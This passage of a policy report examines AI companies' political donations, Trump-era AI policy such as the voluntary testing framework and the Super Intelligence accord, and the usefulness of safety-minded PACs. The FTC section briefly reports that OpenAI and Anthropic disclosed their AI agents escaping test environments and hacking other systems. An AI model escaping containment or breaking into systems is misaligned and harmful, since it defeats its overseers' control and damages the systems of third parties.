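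If OpenAI's limits bind the Pentagon as firmly as Anthropic's would have, officials accepted from OpenAI what they had refused from Anthropic, and goodwill toward OpenAI is a likely reason. If the limits only restate existing law, OpenAI got the work because it gave the Pentagon what it wanted, and the Brockmans' gift five months earlier isn't needed to explain the deal. Only parts of the contract are public, so outsiders can't be sure which explanation is right.

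### Nvidia's chips

Nvidia faced new export restrictions despite its $1 million gift, though the administration later eased them. Three months after the inauguration, the administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on exports to China. In July 2025, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company said officials had assured it that they would allow the sales. In December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds.

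The donation came before both the restriction and its reversal, so it can't explain the change. Huang's access to the president is a better explanation, but that access may not have come from the donation. He ran the world's most valuable company, and its chips were also a bargaining point in trade talks with China. The government's share of the revenue gave Trump another reason to reverse the restriction.

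Of the cases here, this is the best evidence that closeness to Trump can change policy. The outcome also went against Anthropic, which wanted tighter limits on chip exports.

### Donors who lost anyway

Musk gave more than anyone else and received more, including a post leading the administration's cost-cutting effort, but his influence didn't last. He and Trump fell out in June 2025. On July 4, a week after Musk gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., Trump signed a law ending the federal tax credit for buyers of electric cars, including those made by Musk's company Tesla.

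The administration also disappointed Meta and Google by continuing cases against them that had begun before Trump returned to office. Dropping the cases would have been an obvious favor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, took its case against Meta to trial in April 2025, and the Justice Department kept asking a court to make Google sell Chrome.

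These examples rule out a simple exchange in which a donor pays and the government complies, but donors could still get smaller benefits, such as an early warning or a softer draft of an order, which would leave little trace in public records.

### The turn toward testing

In 2026, the administration moved toward reviewing advanced models before their release, which was in tension with its promise of light regulation. Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security on June 2. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order still aimed to reduce burdensome rules but also called for work with companies to protect computer systems from outside threats.

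Under that order, officials drew up a voluntary framework that lets companies submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. Companies that take part must meet security requirements, and the government promises to protect their intellectual property.

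Anthropic helped review the framework less than two months after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its models. Anthropic had asked for independent safety tests of the most powerful systems, so policy moved somewhat toward the company with the worst relations with Trump. The Brockmans' $25 million did not prevent this. But the framework is voluntary, so companies can decline government testing.

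### One accord for six companies

On September 29, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. Some reports list SpaceX as the signer instead of xAI because it had bought xAI by then. The one-page accord asks each company to set up four layers of checks, including outside audits and independent board-level supervision, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

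Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but doesn't specify any. The accord is less demanding than the federal rules Anthropic has advocated, so it better suits companies that want light regulation.

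Brockman represented OpenAI at the meeting, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day, which may explain Brockman's attendance better than his donation does. Amodei also attended, without having made a comparable donation.

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman now oversees AI policy. Officials meant the task force to prevent "overregulation" and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

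On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on dates for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). All six companies have until December 31 to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) reports that they face no penalty for missing the deadline.

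Anthropic therefore has the same obligations under the accord as Musk's company and OpenAI. If the task force later excuses a late audit by a company friendly with the administration but publicly criticizes Anthropic for one, that would be much better evidence of favoritism than anything in the accord.

### The FTC's demands

In September 2025, the month of the Brockmans' gift, the FTC voted 3–0 to order seven chatbot companies to explain how they protect children. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI among them. The FTC was gathering information for a study and didn't accuse any company of breaking the law, but it made no exception for companies whose leaders had given to Trump.

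In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation, which began that summer, reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, which explains the choice of targets better than politics does.

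Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but it didn't identify them. This doesn't guarantee that the companies will be treated equally in the end, since the commission could still settle with one and sue another.

### The costs of closeness

Some customers punish companies for their leaders' politics. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, citing the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. Pledges to cancel don't show how many people actually cancelled. Tesla's deliveries fell 13 percent in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, while protesters gathered outside its showrooms over Musk's work for Trump. Tesla was also refitting its factories for a new version of its best-selling car, so the boycott explains at most part of the drop.

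OpenAI staff also reportedly objected, though mainly to the Brockmans' other $25 million gift, which went to Leading the Future. Their dissent still shows that an executive's personal donations can cause trouble at work.

Musk's support may also have hurt candidates. Curi singled out the Ohio and Texas Senate races as tests of Musk's influence, and in Michigan the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed attacked his Republican opponent for benefiting from Musk's money. Democrats won all three races, but they also won in many places where Musk was not an issue, so the results can't show that his support made anyone lose.

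In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article by two campaigners, makes a similar claim about Palantir. Six of the eight members of Congress who had received the most from Palantir executives lost. The Democratic wave could also explain many of those losses.

### A Democratic Congress

When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, they will be able to use its committees to subpoena documents and compel executives to testify. Campaign filings show when the Brockmans gave, but not what they or OpenAI's lobbyists discussed with officials around that time. Emails and calendars might show whether anyone linked a gift to a decision.

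The campaigners in *In These Times* want Democrats to question AI chief executives about safety failures, surveillance and the effects on workers. Lawmakers have been less specific. Chris Van Hollen's AI plan includes examining how the sector finances itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned Sacks's status as a temporary government employee in 2025. By early December 2026, no incoming committee chair appeared to have announced an investigation of AI companies' gifts to Trump's causes.

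If Congress investigated AI companies' ties to the administration, OpenAI and Musk's companies would have the most to explain. OpenAI has some protection because it has hired more former Biden officials than any other AI company. Trump could tell his officials not to cooperate, but he can't veto an investigation as he could a bill.

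## Are PACs a good tool for AI safety advocates?

People who want stricter AI rules disagree about whether PACs are worth the money. PACs look most useful as a defense, because a lawmaker who expects help against an attack is freer to sponsor a safety bill. They look less useful for winning seats, and they have drawbacks that some other kinds of advocacy don't.

### The case for a counterweight

Like Fairshake, Leading the Future can deter lawmakers without changing voters' minds about its industry. Soon after news of the rival network broke, Daniel Eth, who writes about AI politics, argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that such spending gives politicians a reason to side with the donors regardless of what voters want.

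Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to sponsor an AI safety bill. She cares enough about it to accept a drop of up to 3 percentage points in her chance of reelection. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Her situation | Chance of an attack | Points lost if attacked | Expected loss | Does she sponsor the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 30% | 20 | 6 points | No |
| A defense she is sure of | 30% | 8 | 2.4 points | Yes |
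| A defense she thinks is 50% likely | 30% | 14 | 4.2 points | No |
| No defense, but 49 other sponsors | 6% | 20 | 1.2 points | Yes |

The politician's expected loss is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Without a defense, that loss is twice what she will accept. A PAC's promise to defend her changes her decision, and the PAC only has to spend the money if someone attacks.

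But with these numbers, she would need to be at least 83 percent sure that the promised help was coming. Public First may have spent about $15 million on Alex Bores partly because other candidates were watching and needed to believe it would help them too.

Legislators can also protect each other without a PAC by sponsoring a bill together, as the last row of the table shows. Leading the Future's central super PAC had $31.5 million at the end of June, enough for about three $10 million attacks. If 50 legislators sponsor a bill together, each has only a 3-in-50 chance of being a target, though this doesn't help a legislator who has to act first.

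Eth thought Public First could compete even if its rival spent twice as much. The first ads in a race have more effect than later ones, so the smaller budget buys more per dollar. Voters also want AI regulation, and a politician who can find donors on either side may as well agree with the voters. Spending by both networks would draw attention to AI, which should help the pro-regulation side, since it is more popular.

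Events have partly supported this. Matt Sledge's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026) described general-election candidates competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety. But if voters punish candidates friendly to the industry without prompting, Leading the Future is less of a threat and safety advocates have less need for a PAC to counter it. White found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races backed losers, which should make the next threat less frightening.

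### Why back both parties?

A federal safety law will need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats did not win that many seats in November. President Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes.

Opponents of regulation have an easier task than supporters because 41 senators or one determined committee chair can stop a bill. Sledge suggested that this is why AI super PACs support politicians in safe seats, since a few allies who can block regulation may be as useful to them as allies who can pass laws. A safety PAC has to help build a majority, so it achieves less with the same money.

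Anton Leicht, another writer on AI politics, argues in *The Flood* that members of Congress also need different reasons to support the same bill. A Republican worried about national security and a left-wing populist who distrusts large companies could both vote for outside testing, but each has to explain the vote to their own supporters. Public First's separate committees for Democrats and Republicans follow this logic.

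Voters in both parties already support much of what the network wants. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). For one question, it told respondents that White House officials were considering a formal safety review of advanced models before release. It gave them an argument for the idea and one against, then asked, "Do you support or oppose formal safety review for advanced AI models?" Sixty-five percent supported it, including 64 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans.

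### Could the money make safety partisan?

The same survey suggests that this agreement is fragile. In another question, which didn't mention the White House, respondents chose between light-touch oversight and a safety review. The review was the choice of 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans. The two questions differ in other ways, and the margin of error for each party is wider than the 4.2 points for the whole sample. Still, one plausible explanation is that some Democrats liked a review less when they associated it with Trump's White House, which would mean that party labels already affect opinion on AI.

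Campaign money could strengthen that effect by leading voters to associate AI safety with one party. Public First tried to avoid this by spending more than twice as much through its Republican super PAC as through its Democratic one, not counting the $15 million for Bores. But most of the Republicans it backed lost in November, so its known allies in the new Congress are mainly Democrats. That record may make Republicans less interested in the network's help in 2028.

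Leicht worries most that concentrated spending provokes opposition. He says that because of the AI money, congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position on AI, and some candidates have avoided the subject. Attacks also help the other side raise money. Public First Action's organizers told Axios that their June surge in donations reflected a backlash against super PAC attacks on supporters of regulation.

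Leicht adds that safety groups can frighten lawmakers too. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads against the preemption clause in Lori Trahan's draft bill without mentioning the draft's safety provisions, and one ad ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, fears that other politicians will now hesitate to propose a compromise. But the ads may have helped to narrow the clause.

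His remedy is a larger number of independent groups with different policies and allies, so that opponents can't attack them all as one movement. He acknowledges the counterargument that a single well-funded coalition has more power, but thinks additional money achieves little once a group has established itself. Another difficulty is that several groups funded by the same AI researchers might look like an attempt to hide the donors, as Leading the Future already alleges.

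### How voters react to AI money

Voters seem to care what an AI group wants as well as where its money comes from. *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas* (Doherty, Goodman et al., 2026) reported on an April Politico poll. The polling firm, Public First, is separate from the network of the same name. It surveyed 2,035 adults, according to Guavy's *Industry Backed Groups Face Public Trust Crisis Amid Midterm Elections*.

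The poll asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates. Respondents were much less likely to pick one backed by a group seeking looser AI regulation than one backed by a group seeking stricter rules, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026).

That is good news for safety PACs if voters learn what the donors want, but an opponent's ad would more likely say that an AI company is buying the election. Voters respond more harshly to the money when polls describe it this way. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports an October poll in which voters viewed AI money more negatively than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. In a super PAC's own survey of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, a majority of likely voters also said AI money would make them less likely to support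 a candidate.

None of these polls measures what people do in a real election, where most voters never find out who paid for an ad. Bores's race gives mixed evidence. The day before the primary, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores had gained support after Leading the Future attacked him, but Bores lost.

Anthropic's role makes the problem worse for safety advocates. Unlike a scientist who warns about dangerous models, a campaign funded by a company that sells them can't say it has nothing to gain. Campaign Legal Center puts Anthropic and OpenAI in the same "incredibly small group" of rich donors and compares their methods with those of the oil and drug industries. The ban on using Anthropic's donations for elections does little to change that impression, because few voters will hear about it.

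### The Carrick Flynn race

Safety-minded donors had tried to win a House primary with a super PAC once before. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, funded Protect Our Future, a super PAC whose stated goal was to prevent pandemics. Its largest effort was for Carrick Flynn, a Democrat running in Oregon's new 6th District. Flynn was a political newcomer with ties to effective altruism who had written about superintelligent AI.

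Protect Our Future PAC spent $10.5 million supporting Carrick Flynn and $936,000 opposing a candidate, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* (2022). Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022) calls the $11.4 million total a record for one PAC's spending for a candidate in a House primary.

Another $846,000 came through Justice Unites Us, a super PAC that said it wanted to support Asian Americans in politics. Flynn is white, and he was the only candidate it had spent money on. Voters could not find out until after the primary that Protect Our Future had supplied the money.

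Flynn lost badly to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. She led by 41 percent to 19 percent in early returns when he conceded, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). The Hill's *Hispanic Caucus takes a victory lap after underdog win in Oregon* (2022) reports that outside groups had spent more than $13 million for Flynn and about $1.6 million for Salinas, most of it from the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus.

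Eth's *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* drew lessons from Flynn's defeat three years before Eth defended Public First. Eth thought Flynn would probably have won if he had held local office first. Flynn had only recently moved back to Oregon and had voted in 2 of the previous 30 elections. Eth doubted that the size of the spending was the main problem, because other candidates were winning with $1 million or $2 million of support from Bankman-Fried. But those candidates had more political experience, and $11 million is harder for voters to overlook.

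A local Democratic organizer who replied to Eth gave more weight to the ads, which sometimes appeared three times in an hour-long program but left Flynn's history and platform unclear. The organizer counted fewer than 10 donations to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family and more than 750 to Salinas, and thought donors should have noticed. In Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022), a rival candidate's campaign manager said the spending made the election a referendum on Flynn.

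The attack on Salinas also hurt the donors' own cause, because their group wanted Congress to work on pandemics and had spent nearly $1 million antagonizing a likely member. Salinas became the Democratic nominee, and a local Democrat complained in *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD 6* that her supporters had used up money answering the ads and now faced a close general election.

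Jeff Kaufman, who gave to Flynn, writes in *Coming Around to Political Donations* that he learned to look for candidates whom local voters had already elected to office. That was one reason he later gave to Bores, who came much closer to winning than Flynn had. The comparison supports Eth's view that experience matters, though Bores also lost despite heavy outside spending in his favor.

### Donations and government jobs

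Supporting a candidate can also make it harder to work in government. Even donations of less than $200 can be public if they go through an online platform such as ActBlue. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an October 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, describes someone who reportedly lost a political appointment because of an old $25 donation to Hillary Clinton.

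The White House screens about 4,000 political appointees for loyalty, but the government may not legally screen the roughly 2.4 million career civil servants this way. Even so, one person who talked to about seven people working in policy guesses that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20 percent harder to get a civil service job under Trump. The $25 story is secondhand.

Some people in these forums disputed the warning. Replying to Eric Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch wrote that effective altruists were "far too paranoid" about their careers and that "nobody cares" because people don't look up donations. A reader of the LessWrong post thought that being so calculating about donations would itself put Republicans off. Another answered that Republican staff members are just as careful.

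Abramovitch is probably right about most employers. But, as *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* argues, the few jobs that do involve screening include some of the most influential ones in AI policy, and a $50 gift does so little for a candidate that even a small risk may not be worth it. One reader there asked whether giving $4 to one party and $1 to the other would be a hedge. The LessWrong author thinks it wouldn't, and estimates that offsetting a past gift takes a gift about five times as large to the other party, along with a good story about a change of heart.

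The LessWrong post advises people who are well suited to government to avoid donating, or to donate only to the party they hope to work for, and says most technical researchers should feel free to donate. This seems sensible, but it won't protect everyone. The post notes that a public connection to AI safety may be a bigger obstacle to government work than a donation, and Collin Burns's removal from CAISI suggests that working for Anthropic can also be an obstacle.

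Donors can avoid the public record by giving to a 501(c)(4) instead. That protects their careers but invites the criticism that Transformer made of Public First Action's anonymous donors.

### Other ways to spend the money

Donations made directly to candidates probably help them more per dollar than super PAC ads do. The campaign controls the message and can spend the money on staff. Television stations must also sell candidates airtime at their lowest rates shortly before an election. The LessWrong post puts the advantage at more than five to one in most races.

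But the limits keep the totals small. A reader of Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* compared $880,000 in direct gifts with $25 million in super PAC spending on AI-related races. If a dollar given directly is worth five super PAC dollars, the direct gifts would be worth $4.4 million in super PAC spending, which is useful but far less than $25 million. Direct gifts would have to be about 28 times as effective per dollar to match the super PACs. Kaufman sees the limits as a reason for ordinary donors to give, because a billionaire can't give a candidate more than they can, and money in charitable funds can't go to candidates at all.

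Issue ads let a group argue about a bill without choosing a candidate, and Anthropic's restricted gifts can help pay for them. Issue ads also suit a short legislative fight, as in Trahan's case. But an issue ad from an AI-funded group can provoke the same suspicion as a campaign ad, and it does less to protect a lawmaker whom opponents are trying to unseat.

Ballot measures avoid the problem of tainted candidates, and voters used them against the industry in November's data center votes. Kalla and Broockman's experiments also suggest that persuasion works better in ballot measure campaigns than in general elections. However, only about half the states let citizens put a law on the ballot, and Congress could preempt it afterward. Voters might also find it harder to judge a 30-page law on auditing frontier models than a plan to build a data center nearby.

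Direct lobbying is cheaper than a large campaign. Anthropic's total spending on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 was less than a quarter of what Public First's super PACs spent on Bores. Lobbyists can work on the wording of a bill with members of both parties without trying to defeat anyone. But they can do little for a bill's sponsor who faces $8 million in attack ads.

A super PAC is better suited to that emergency than any of these alternatives. It could hold most of its money in reserve and spend it when someone attacks a lawmaker of either party who sponsored a safety bill. This would give opponents fewer reasons to respond than choosing champions and spending millions to elect them. But lawmakers may not trust a defense they have never seen work, and the candidate lost in the most expensive test of it so far.
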